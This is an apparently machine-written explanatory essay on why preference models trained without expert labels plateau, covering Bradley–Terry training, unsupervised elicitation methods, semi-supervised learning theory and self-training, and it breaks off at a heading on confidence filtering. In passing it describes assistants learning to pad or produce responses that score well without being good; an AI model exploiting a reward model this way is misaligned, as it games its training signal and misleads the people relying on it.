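# Why preference models trained without expert labels stop improving, and where a few expert labels help

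## Preference models, their sources of labels, and what counts as a plateau

A preference model, or reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how good the response is. Developers of language models use it in place of human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to turn a pretrained language model into an assistant, people compare pairs of responses. A preference model then learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant until its responses score higher. Developers also use the scores to pick the best of several drafts.

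Preference models are usually trained on comparisons because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. Comparisons are still expensive. Lambert estimates that a typical contract for human preference data costs about half a million dollars, and that much of the first batches is thrown away. On some tasks, nobody available can judge the answers reliably, whatever the budget. Both problems give developers a reason to train preference models with few or no expert judgements, and raise the question of how accurate such models can become.

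### From comparisons to scores

The most common design, which Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course, sets out in code, takes a language model and adds a small output layer that produces a single score at the end of the response. Each training example holds a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the scores to the choices. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any real number, turns this into

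$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the average over all comparisons of

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose the model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is about 82%. If the label favours A, the loss is 0.20 and training widens the gap slightly. If the label favours B, the loss is 1.70 and training narrows the gap, with a correction about four and a half times as strong.

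Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would have given the same result, since only the difference enters the formula. A raw score therefore has no absolute meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and its effects downstream. Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the truly preferred response gets the higher score. Guessing yields 50%. Accuracy doesn't reflect confidence, so a model that gives the better response a 51% chance of being preferred gets the same accuracy as one that gives it 99%.

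The Bradley–Terry model is a convenient simplification, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between scores matters, and it makes no difference who the annotator is. In practice, all four are often false. The last matters most here because the loss contains no term for who supplied a label or how competent that person was. If labellers repeatedly favour the wrong response in the same kind of comparison, the model fits their mistake as though it were a preference.

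### Where the labels come from

For the purpose of accuracy, an expert label is a judgement by someone competent to tell which of two responses is better. Careful human annotators can still be a weak source of labels, as they were in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), where five annotators judged which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels were perfectly consistent with one another but only 60% correct on the test comparisons, while a model trained on the correct answers reached about 80%.

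| Source of label | Who or what decides | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | A person able to tell which response is better | Disagreement between experts on close or value-laden pairs |
| Crowd worker | A paid or volunteer labeller, often one per comparison | Random slips, plus shared tastes such as a liking for length |
| Judge model with written principles | A language model prompted with rules that people wrote | The judge's recurring biases, and gaps in the rules |
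| Pseudo-label | The model in training, or an earlier version of it | The errors the model already makes |
| None | No one; the training objective rewards consistency or confidence | A score that tracks some other feature than the wanted one |

In narrow domains, a program can label replies. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a reply entirely in lower case, where code can check which of two replies complies. Such a label is as good as an expert's if the rule covers everything people want from the reply, and otherwise it is a weak label.

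Non-expert labels contain both random mistakes and shared biases. As examples of bias, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a labeller who prefers the longer response because it looks more helpful, or who rewards confidence in a wrong answer. A simulation in *ABC-Align* (2026) separates the two kinds of error. A hidden vector of 20 weights determines the true quality of every item. One labeller applies those weights but adds fresh random noise to each comparison, while a "biased teacher" applies weights tilted in a fixed wrong direction and adds no noise. With enough comparisons, a model fitted to the noisy labeller recovers the true direction because the noise averages out, but a model fitted to the biased teacher recovers the tilted direction. It follows from the geometry that if the tilt is 18 degrees, the model misorders a tenth of all random pairs in this set-up, and more labels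 from the same teacher don't reduce that fraction.

Judge models make systematic errors more often than random ones, since the same model with the same instructions tends to repeat its mistakes. They also depend on human supervision, both from the people who wrote the principles and from whatever feedback shaped the judge. Lambert reports that prompted judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks, though they cost less to set up and developers use them widely.

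The last two rows of the table overlap because a method may start with no labelled examples and then generate its own pseudo-labels. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), from Wen and colleagues, does this by searching for a set of labels that the pretrained model can easily predict from one another and that satisfy simple logical rules. Other methods, such as Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), never assign labels during training. CCS searches the model's activations for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive confident, opposite values. Researchers call both methods unsupervised elicitation, which means drawing out, without task labels, a concept that the pretrained model already represents.

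Semi-supervised and weakly supervised learning are two intermediate arrangements. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) describes semi-supervised learning as combining a supervised objective on a small labelled set with an unsupervised objective on a large unlabelled one. In weakly supervised learning, every example may have a label, but the labels come from sources known to be imperfect. A project can be both at once, with a few hundred expert labels, many thousands of crowd labels and a larger pool of unlabelled comparisons.

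### Supervision that "unsupervised" methods still use

Most methods called "unsupervised" still depend on human choices. *Position* (Lao, 2026) argues this for computer vision, where people choose a model's images, its pretrained starting point and the variations it should ignore. For example, a person decides whether the model should ignore mirror reversal, which is harmless for recognising a cat but ruinous for reading a road sign. Among 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title at one leading conference between 2020 and 2025, Lao found growing reliance on models pretrained elsewhere. Human choices also enter preference modelling in at least four places.

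People influence the labels most obviously through the wording of the prompt, including the criteria it names. To train a reward model for a general assistant, Wen and colleagues gave the pretrained model the statement "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B" and had it judge whether the statement was true of each pair. Small details of the prompt also matter. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues removed a stray space from the end of the prompts and accuracy rose, particularly when the prompt included a few examples.

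People also write the consistency rules. The rule for comparisons, that A and B cannot each be better than the other, gives no information about which is better. But on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, Shrivastava and colleagues report that the consistency groups in Wen and colleagues' set-up came from the true labels. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all appear as answers to a question about the largest European city that is not a seat of government, and all four had to receive the same label. A model with high confidence in its label for one answer could then apply that label to the other three. The TruthfulQA result is therefore weaker evidence of learning without labels. The rules for mathematics problems and for response pairs do not give away labels in this way.

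The starting model may already have been trained on human preferences. Wen and colleagues note that the Llama 2 chat models were post-trained on nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million items of preference feedback. A reward model built from such a model without new labels still relies on the old ones. Wen and colleagues avoided this by starting from pretrained models with no instruction tuning, so their test is much stricter than most.

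Researchers can also use labelled data after training, to choose among results. CCS finds a direction but does not identify which end means "true", so Wen and colleagues, following the method's inventors, report whichever end scores better. Canavan and colleagues choose the end in a similar way, and use the network layer where CCS worked best on an unmodified benchmark. Choosing between two ends needs only one bit of information, which a handful of reliable labels can supply. Choosing a checkpoint, the saved version of a model at a given moment in training, can matter more. When Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM on pairs of assistant responses, label accuracy climbed to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the algorithm had finished a batch of 256 examples. They declined to report the early peak as the method's result because finding it, and so knowing when to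 stop, requires labelled validation data.

For preference models, the useful question is how much each part of the method reveals about what experts would say on these comparisons. The rule that A and B cannot both win reveals nothing about that. A checkpoint picked on expert-labelled data may reveal a lot, and a result that depends on it is evidence for using a few labels, whatever the paper's title calls it. One can object more broadly that the line between supervised and unsupervised is a matter of words, because all learning rests on human assumptions. Lao accepts that it does and asks for those assumptions to be disclosed.

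### Three meanings of a plateau

In each round of self-training, a model labels data and then trains on its own labels. Let $A(n,k)$ be the model's pairwise accuracy against expert judgement on held-out comparisons, after $k$ rounds of self-training on $n$ unlabelled comparisons. A plateau is a range over which $A$ no longer rises although developers keep adding unlabelled data, rounds or computing power. People use "plateau" for three different findings.

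In one kind of plateau, accuracy stops improving as the number of training examples, $n$, grows. Shrivastava and colleagues compared training sets of roughly 2,000 and 30,000 examples, on grade-school mathematics and on pairs of assistant responses. Fine-tuning on the benchmarks' reference labels gained about 10 percentage points from the larger set. Their unsupervised methods gained less, in most cases nothing, and some fell to between 50 and 55%, close to guessing. At smaller sizes, Wen and colleagues raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 0.74 to 0.79 with Claude 4 Sonnet by increasing the number of unlabelled pairs from 512 to 5,000. The two results don't establish a single curve that climbs for a few thousand examples and then goes flat, because they come from different methods, models and tests, and Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM on the large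 sets.

In another kind of plateau, the data stay fixed and accuracy stops improving with $k$. Shrivastava and colleagues, for example, found that going beyond two rounds of relabelling added a point or two at most. Such a plateau is little evidence about whether fresh comparisons would help.

The third finding is a lasting gap between the label-free model's accuracy $A$ and the accuracy $A_E$ of a second model of the same kind, trained on the same comparisons with expert labels. The gap $A_E - A$ is lasting if it persists as $n$ and $k$ grow. This finding concerns the level of accuracy, while the other two concern its slope, so either kind can occur without the other. A label-free model may stop improving because it has caught up with the expert-trained one, which is hardly a defect, or it may keep improving and remain behind.

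Researchers often report the share of the gap that a method recovers, $(A - A_0)/(A_E - A_0)$, where $A_0$ is the accuracy of the untrained model. This share depends heavily on the size of the training set. If an untrained model scores 50%, an expert-trained one 70% and a label-free one 69%, the recovered share is 95%. If a larger data set lifts the expert-trained model to 80% but leaves the label-free one at 69%, the share drops to 63%. Shrivastava and colleagues' best simple method recovered 91 to 99% of the gap in fine-tuning on the small sets, a range that should be read alongside their finding on the large ones.

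A flat accuracy curve may also be too short or too noisy to show a plateau. Wen and colleagues' test set of response pairs had 933 comparisons. At 68% accuracy, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about ±3 points, so a real gain of one point per doubling of the training data could easily go unnoticed. Testing two models on the same comparisons reduces the uncertainty somewhat, but showing that accuracy has stopped rising still requires several training set sizes and repeated runs.

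### Expert disagreement and stalled assistants

Even a perfect preference model would score below 100% accuracy when experts disagree. A model tested against the label of one randomly chosen expert does best by predicting the majority preference every time. If a share $p_i$ of qualified experts prefers response A in comparison $i$, the model's accuracy is then the average of $\max(p_i, 1-p_i)$. This ceiling is higher than the rate at which two experts agree, though the two are easy to confuse. For example, if experts split in the same proportion on every pair and two of them agreed 63% of the time, the majority would include about 75% of the experts, so the ceiling would be about 75%.

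*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, had three annotators with doctoral training independently rank the reports for each task. Their initial agreement was 63%, and discussion raised it to about 85%. The benchmark had already excluded pairs that differed widely in quality, so the remaining reports were hard to rank. It also dropped the cases on which the annotators never reached consensus. This raises the maximum accuracy a preference model can reach on the remaining comparisons, but it also removes some of those on which expert judgment is most in doubt.

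The ceiling varies from pair to pair. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) hides one annotator's vote in HelpSteer3, a public set of human preferences, and tests whether the other votes predict it. When the remaining annotators all prefer the same response, the hidden vote is more likely to agree with them if their preferences are stronger. A test set with many weak preferences will therefore have a low ceiling for any model, so plateaus measured on different test sets are not directly comparable.

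Disagreement is not always noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) explains that the standard procedure assumes that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers the true signal. Critics of the last assumption reply that annotators may value different things, in which case more labels would measure the split more precisely without removing it. Comparison with an expert-trained model is useful whether the disagreement comes from noise or from different values, because both models face the same ceiling on the same test. If both stop at 75%, the test is probably what limits them. If one stops at 75% and the other at 68%, disagreement among the experts does not explain the difference.

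The assistant can also stall separately from the preference model. Developers often track a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained assistant's response to a baseline's. The win rate can stop rising while the preference model is still getting better, because the training algorithm has run out of useful changes or because the assistant has found responses that score well without being good. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" for this reason. When Wen and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 training pairs, their label-free reward model was less accurate on RewardBench, on average, than one trained on production-grade human labels. Yet the assistants trained against the two reward models scored equally on average, with the label-free one ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and code. A reward model judged the assistants,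 so we don't know whether experts would have rated them equal.

### The claim and its two arguments

The claim is that a preference model trained without any expert labels reaches a plateau of the third kind. In such a plateau, the model's accuracy settles below that of a comparable model trained on expert labels, and more unlabelled data or more rounds of training do not close the gap. One argument for the claim is that unlabelled comparisons fit many different scores equally well, including a score and its exact reverse, so the data alone cannot identify the experts' preference. The other is that a model trained on its own judgements receives its systematic errors back as labels and has no other source of information to correct them.

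## Why unlabelled comparisons do not settle which preference is meant

Suppose a developer has a million medical questions, each with two answers from a chatbot, and nobody has judged any of the pairs. From this collection, the developer can work out how long the answers tend to be, how often the chatbot recommends seeing a doctor and how often its two answers contradict each other, but not which answer a doctor would choose.

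Unlabelled pairs show which outputs occur but not which one is better, so many scoring rules fit them equally well. The choice among those rules therefore has to depend on something other than the pairs. More pairs don't improve that choice, so accuracy can rise only as far as the chosen rule agrees with the expert's standard.

### What the pairs leave open

The claim that many rules "fit equally well" can be made exact. Describe each pair by $d$, the features of answer A minus the features of answer B, and suppose the developer shuffles which answer comes first. Then $d$ and $-d$ are equally common, so the density $m$ of the unlabelled pairs satisfies $m(d)=m(-d)$. Now take any scoring rule with weights $w$, and suppose that experts really do choose A with the Bradley–Terry probability $\sigma(w\cdot d)$. The pairs in which A wins have density $2\sigma(w\cdot d)\,m(d)$, those in which B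 wins have density $2\sigma(-w\cdot d)\,m(d)$, and each kind makes up half the data. The two together give

$$\tfrac12\cdot 2\sigma(w\cdot d)\,m(d)+\tfrac12\cdot 2\sigma(-w\cdot d)\,m(d)=m(d),$$

because $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$. The weights have dropped out. The developer would see the same million pairs whether doctors liked long answers, disliked them or cared only about dosage errors. A further million pairs would give a better estimate of $m$ and no information about $w$.

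The first step has an exception when the chatbot has already learned from human judgements. The answers it produces most often will then tend to be ones that people approved of, so frequency becomes a weak label.

### A score and its reverse

Objectives for training without labels usually reward confidence or consistency. To reward confidence, a developer might minimise the average entropy, or uncertainty, of the predicted probability $q=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$. Reversing the sign of every score turns $q$ into $1-q$, which has the same entropy, so a model that is 95% sure of A gets the same loss as one that is 95% sure of B. Consistency rules have the same weakness. If a rule requires that A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C, then any ranking that satisfies it also satisfies it in reverse. In self-training, a reversed model produces reversed labels and fits them just as well.

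All of these objectives satisfy $J(r)=J(-r)$ for every score $r$. Leaving ties aside, if $r$ is right on a share $a$ of comparisons, $-r$ is right on $1-a$. A score with 80% accuracy therefore has the same loss as its negative, which has 20% accuracy. Picking between them at random gives 50% accuracy on average, however accurate the better one is.

Gradient descent does not break the tie if it starts from random output weights. Write the score as $r=w\cdot h_\theta$, where $h_\theta$ is the network's internal representation and $w$ is the output layer. Since $J(w,\theta)=J(-w,\theta)$, flipping the sign of $w$ flips the gradient for $w$ and leaves the gradient for $\theta$ unchanged. Two runs that start at $w_0$ and $-w_0$, with the same initial $\theta$ and the same data, therefore keep opposite output weights and identical $\theta$ at every step, and they finish with opposite scores. If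 $w_0$ is drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero, the two outcomes are equally likely.

The simplest ambiguity is between a preference and its reverse. Suppose the medical answers vary independently in length and correctness. A score for length can be as confident and as transitive as a score for correctness, which leaves four candidates: longer, shorter, correct and incorrect. An expert who picks a short correct answer over a long incorrect one rules out "longer" and "incorrect". If the expert then picks a long correct answer over a short incorrect one, only "correct" remains. Two labels are enough here because the comparisons separate the candidates and the expert's standard is one of the four.

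Comparisons within a prompt have a related symmetry, since adding the same constant to all of that prompt's scores does not change them. This does not affect pairwise accuracy. Agreement among judges also has a symmetry, because agreement alone cannot determine whose judgments to trust and whose to reverse.

### How a pretrained model breaks the tie

A pretrained language model has already learned from human text which kinds of answer tend to appear near words such as "more helpful", and reversing the labels does not change these associations.

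An idealised version of Internal Coherence Maximization, the method that searches for labels a pretrained model can predict from one another, shows how this works. Let $y_i=\pm1$ be the label on pair $i$. Suppose the model's log-odds for the label $+1$, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of $-1$, are $c_i+b_i$. The term $c_i$ comes from the pattern in the other labelled pairs, and $b_i$ comes from the wording of the statement alone. Flipping all the labels reverses $c_i$ but leaves $b_i$ as it was. The log-probability of the label on pair $i$ therefore changes from

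$$\log\sigma(y_ic_i+y_ib_i)\quad\text{to}\quad\log\sigma(y_ic_i-y_ib_i).$$

If every $b_i$ is zero, both labellings get the same total, so the search doesn't favour either. Otherwise it picks the labelling that agrees better, on balance, with the model's associations. Real models won't separate pattern from wording so neatly, but only something that plays the role of $b_i$ can break the symmetry. One could test this by replacing the words "true" and "false" with arbitrary symbols and removing the criterion from the prompt. The orientation should then stop tracking the experts'.

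For ordinary words, a language model's associations probably have the right orientation, because people seldom write "more helpful" about the worse of two answers. Orientation may therefore be the easiest part of the problem, and choosing the right concept is harder. A pretrained model may associate "more helpful" with a thorough answer in a case where a doctor would prefer two sentences telling the patient to go to hospital. More unlabelled pairs would not correct this. They add more terms $b_i$ biased in the same direction, so the search more strongly favours whichever feature the associations already favour. Experiments on salience examine how often that feature is the wrong one.

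### The value of the first few labels

Castelli and Cover (1995, 1996) studied a simpler version of this problem. They considered data from two classes, each with its own distribution, and asked what labelled and unlabelled examples each contribute. Dan, Leqi and colleagues (2018) restate the 1995 paper's assumptions in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning*. There are only two classes, the unlabelled data are a mixture whose components match the true classes, and the learner knows the mixture exactly. The mixture must also be identifiable, meaning it splits into its components in only one way.

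Under those assumptions, both components can be identified from unlimited unlabelled data, but not which is which. Labelled examples provide the evidence for choosing between the two remaining hypotheses. Without any, the error stays at chance, and Castelli and Cover show that it approaches the lowest attainable level exponentially fast as the number of labelled examples grows.

Orienting a preference scale is a problem of this kind. Suppose that unlabelled training has produced a scale that agrees with experts on 80% of comparisons once it points the right way. An expert labels $n$ random comparisons, with $n$ odd, and the developer reverses the scale if it disagrees with most of the labels. The probability of ending up with the wrong direction is

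$$e_n=\sum_{k=0}^{(n-1)/2}\binom{n}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{\,n-k},$$

and the expected accuracy is $0.8-0.6\,e_n$.

| Expert labels | Chance of the wrong direction | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 68% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 76.5% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 79.3% |

Even a thousand labels used this way would leave accuracy at 80%, because the developer uses them only to decide whether to keep the scale or reverse it. To do better, the developer has to use the labels to change the scale itself. It is also harder to tell which way a less accurate scale should point. At 60% accuracy, five labels give the wrong direction 32% of the time, and eleven labels do so 25% of the time.

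The calculation assumes that the labels are independent and cover the same mix of comparisons as the test, so five labels on drafts of a single poem would be much less informative. General guarantees require more labels than the exact calculation. For the same 80% agreement, Dan and colleagues' bound for majority voting requires 64 labels in each of the two regions to bring the chance of a wrong assignment below 5%.

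### Where preference data break the assumptions

Preference data come closest to meeting the assumption that the learner knows the mixture, because a developer can generate millions of pairs from a fixed set of prompts and a fixed chatbot. This holds only until the chatbot changes.

The assumption that the components match the classes is much less plausible. As the calculation with $m(d)$ showed, every scoring rule splits the same pairs into winners and losers differently, so the mixture is identifiable only if something restricts the shape of the components. *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples When the Model Is Imperfect* describes an identifiable mixture with one pure component per class as the simplest and best understood case, but one that is unlikely in most realistic situations.

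The two-class case also understates how many labels are needed. Suppose the pairs fall into 20 equally common kinds, such as code, essays and medical advice, and a scale may match expert preferences for some kinds and reverse them for others. A scale that rewards length would do this if experts wanted long essays and short code. The expert must then decide the scale's direction separately for each kind. With comparisons drawn at random, the expert would have to label about 72 on average before every kind had at least one label. Dan and colleagues find the same growth in a more general setting, where matching $K$ classes to $K$ regions takes on the order of $K\log K$ labelled examples.

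### When unlabelled data help

Castelli and Cover assume a helpful structure and measure its value. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), Ben-David, Lu and Pál make no assumptions about the labels and ask how much unlabelled data can help. They give the semi-supervised learner perfect knowledge of the unlabelled distribution, which is more than any real data set could provide, and compare it with a learner that sees only labelled examples.

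One case that Ben-David and colleagues study is a threshold on a line, such as the score above which an answer is acceptable. The simple supervised rule places the cut at the last labelled example on one side. The semi-supervised rule finds the gap between the two sides and places the cut so that half of the unlabelled data in the gap lie on each side. To get the error below 5% with 95% confidence, 60 labels are enough for the supervised rule and 37 for the semi-supervised one. They prove that, as the target error shrinks, knowing the distribution can reduce the number of labels by at most a factor of about two. This is because stretching the line can make any smooth distribution uniform, so the shape of the distribution does not help the learner locate the threshold. They prove a similar limit for unions of intervals and conjecture that some constant limits the gain for every class of rules.

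Knowing the distribution can help more than that in other problems. Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019) prove in *The Information-Theoretic Value of Unlabeled Data in Semi-Supervised Learning* that the saving in labels grows as $\log n$ when the label copies one of $n$ yes-or-no features and the learner must find out which. This is closer to choosing a concept than to placing a threshold. Unlabelled data can help with this choice by showing which rules almost never disagree, since the learner doesn't have to tell those apart. If the longer answer is nearly always the correct one, confusing length with correctness causes few errors until the data change. But the learner still needs labels, and Golovnev and colleagues find no saving for the class of all possible functions.

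Most practical methods add an assumption about the data, commonly that classes form clusters and the boundary between them runs through a region with few examples. Ben-David and colleagues show that this assumption can mislead even when each class forms a single cluster. If two equal bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 are centred at 0 and 2, the best boundary is at 1, which is the densest point of the combined data. Preference data probably look similar, because many pairs are near-ties. Their differences in quality are concentrated around zero, which is where the boundary between "A is better" and "B is better" belongs. A method that looks for a sparse region will instead favour a feature on which pairs split sharply, such as whether an answer refuses the request.

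A wrong assumption can also cause errors that labels can't correct. Some methods first discard rules that fit the structure of the unlabelled data poorly, then use labels to choose among the rest. Ben-David and colleagues prove that if the expert's rule has been discarded, and every remaining rule disagrees with it on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, the error stays above $\varepsilon$ however many labels follow. For preference models, this is a reason to use the expert labels before the unlabelled data has narrowed the candidate rules.

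These results do not show that unlabelled data are useless. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, note that semi-supervised methods reach a target error with fewer labels in favourable situations but seem to gain nothing in others. Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, wrote that the conditions for improvement were still not fully understood. The limit of two for thresholds should not be carried over to language models either. Under a strong version of the cluster assumption, Ben-David and colleagues limit the saving to a factor of $d$, the number of dimensions. This limit is restrictive on a line, but much less so in a language model's representation, where $d$ is in the thousands.

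They say any large gain requires strong prior knowledge of how labels relate to the data, and that condition applies here too. A pretrained model's associations are knowledge of this kind, and people supplied them by writing the text it was trained on.

### Labels do not identify everything either

One objection is that the argument holds unlabelled data to a standard that labelled data also fail. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of a human choice as

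$$\ell=\eta+\beta\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the judge would see after careful thought, $\beta\ge0$ measures how much of it the judge notices, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a liking for the first answer or a familiar format. An even split of votes may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that few people noticed. The votes reveal only the total $\ell$. For any rewards whatever, including the exact reverse of the true ones, some set of defaults reproduces the data perfectly.

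The ambiguity is milder if the defaults are zero. Any rewards that order each compared pair as the majority did will then fit, given suitable values of $\beta$, so the votes show the direction of each preference but not its size. Even so, Bradley–Terry training can get the direction wrong. In Xing's example, three answers have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The majority favours the better answer in every pair, but the gap between the second and third is easy to see, and the log-odds for that pair are five times those for each of the other two. If the three pairs are equally common and all the log-odds are small, the fitted scores are in the ratio 8 to 10 to 0, which puts the second answer above the best one because of its larger majority over the third.

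Real votes show signs of such a misfit, though it is small. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. With a single score per model, 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds could not be explained, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise. The best such scores lost only about 0.003 bits of information per comparison. Xing also points out that pooling different prompts and voters could produce the same pattern without any lapse of attention.

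A second result, on pooling, comes from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025). Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that if people fall into types with different rewards, and the developer wants to rank responses by average reward, no method can reliably learn the ranking from anonymous comparisons. In one of their examples, 90% of people slightly prefer response 2, giving it a reward of 1 against 0.5 for response 1. The other 10% find response 2 offensive and give it −10 against 0.5. Response 1 has the higher average reward, 0.5 against −0.1, but response 2 wins about 56% of the votes. Response 2 would win the same share if everyone preferred it by a reward of 0.24, and it would then have the higher average reward, so anonymous votes can't show which response has the higher average.

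Standard training on pooled votes ranks responses by how often each beats a randomly drawn alternative, which voting theorists call the Borda count. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developer included. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 survey questions and found that a different mix of alternatives would change the ranking in 306 of them. Developers can approximately correct for this if they know that two labels came from the same person, and they can learn the best policy if every type of annotator labels every comparison. In a simulation with three types of annotator who differed in their taste for length, a reward model trained on pooled votes agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test cases. Training on cases where all three types agreed raised this to 93.9%.

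### How much of the argument survives

Both results concern a hidden quantity, either the reward after careful thought or the average reward across people. To achieve high pairwise accuracy, a model needs only the majority's choice in each comparison, which enough expert labels on comparisons of the same kind reveal. In the example with the offended minority, a model that predicts a win for response 2 scores well on held-out votes, whether or not that outcome is desirable. Xing's example with three answers is different because the labels reveal every majority, but the single score fails to represent them.

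The objection is reasonable when the experts are inattentive. Specialists who skim two long answers and pick the tidier one supply weak labels, and using those labels as the anchor would set the orientation and the choice of concept by the wrong standard.

Careful labels carry information about the experts' choices, but unlabelled pairs do so only when prior knowledge connects them to those choices. This argument does not establish how large the gap is between a label-free preference model and an expert-trained one. Ben-David and colleagues observe that a supervised learner can often use the same prior knowledge, and an expert-trained preference model that starts from the same pretrained model can use the same associations. With enough labels and successful training, it should do at least as well as the label-free model. It may do no better if the associations already match the experts' standard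 as closely as a model of that size can, and it may do worse if the labels are few or careless. The gap should be wider on specialist judgements that seldom appear in writing than on helpfulness in everyday conversation, where the pretraining data includes a great deal of text by people who share the standard.

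## Why a model trained on its own judgements repeats its errors

The other argument for a plateau is that a model's own labels include its mistakes. Suppose a preference model based on a pretrained model's associations agrees with experts on 80% of comparisons. To improve it without hiring anyone, a developer could have it label a million new pairs and train it on those labels. But the simulation with the biased teacher showed that more labels average out random mistakes, not systematic ones.

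### Random and systematic errors

Let $p$ be the share of experts who prefer A to B. A labeller reports one expert's choice but, with probability $\varepsilon$, reports the opposite by accident. The share of labels that favour A is then

$$p'=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p'-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $p'$ lies on the same side of one half as $p$. The Bradley–Terry loss for the pair is lowest when $\sigma(r_A-r_B)=p'$, so the output that most experts prefer still gets the higher score, but by a smaller margin. If every expert prefers A and the labeller flips 20% of the labels, the model learns a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39. The developer also needs more labels. At a flip rate of 20%, the signal shrinks to 60%, and detecting a narrow preference takes about 2.8 times as many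 labels. At 40%, it takes about 25 times as many.

A second labeller makes no random errors but is biased towards padding. In 20% of pairs, a short answer is better than a padded one, and this labeller picks the padded one every time. The model therefore learns to score the padded answer higher. The table compares the two labellers, assuming that pairs fall into recognisable kinds, that experts agree with one another, and that the model follows the majority of the labels within each kind.

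| Labels per kind of comparison | Accuracy if 20% of labels flip at random | Accuracy if the labeller always errs on 20% of kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 80% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 80% |

A developer without expert labels could easily conclude that the biased labeller is better. With enough data, a model trained on the randomly flipped labels is always right, but it agrees with only 80% of fresh labels from the same labeller. A model trained on the biased labels agrees with 100% of fresh labels from its labeller but is right only 80% of the time. The training loss is also misleading, because it can fall almost to zero on the biased labels but not below 0.50 on the flipped ones.

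A model can sometimes exceed 80% and become more accurate than its labeller. A model too simple to recognise padded answers can't copy the labeller's error exactly, and associations learned in pretraining may counteract the error. This improvement comes from the model's limitations or prior knowledge, and more of the same labels would not increase it.

### One round of self-training

In self-training, the labeller is the model itself. Let $g=r_A-r_B$ be its current gap on an unlabelled pair. The model labels the pair A if $g$ is positive and B if $g$ is negative, which researchers call a hard pseudo-label. Training then minimises $-\log\sigma(|g|)$. If the pair had no connection to any other, a training step with learning rate $\eta$ would change the size of the gap by

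$$\Delta|g|=\eta\,\bigl(1-\sigma(|g|)\bigr),$$

which is always positive. A pair with a gap of 0.4 starts at 60% confidence, and training may raise that to 90%, but the answer that was ahead stays ahead. The model has become more confident without becoming more accurate. Soft pseudo-labels, which use the model's own probability $\sigma(g)$ as the target instead of a verdict, don't even raise confidence. The gradient is $\sigma(g)-\sigma(g)=0$, so nothing changes.

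If the model can fit a set of decisions, training on that set therefore returns the same decisions, so the set is a fixed point. This is true whether the set contains no errors or 200 errors in 1,000 pairs.

Real pairs are connected because they share the model's parameters, and this is how self-training can change a decision. Suppose the score is linear, $r=w\cdot x$, and $d_i$ is the difference between the features of the two answers in pair $i$. If $s_i=\pm1$ is the pseudo-label, a training step on pair $i$ changes the gap on pair $j$ by

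$$\eta\,\bigl(1-\sigma(|g_i|)\bigr)\,s_i\,(d_i\cdot d_j).$$

Suppose the model narrowly prefers the wrong dosage in one pair but judges nine similar pairs correctly. Training on all ten judgements can correct the one mistake. This reduces scattered errors but not errors about padding, because the pairs most similar to one with a padded answer also have padded answers, and the model gets those wrong too.

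A preference model's accuracy can also fall while its decisions stay the same. If it favors padded answers, an assistant trained against it will learn to pad. When the share of pairs in which a padded answer competes with a better short one grows from 20% to 30%, a preference model that gets all such pairs wrong and all others right drops from 80% accuracy to 70%.

### Filtering by confidence

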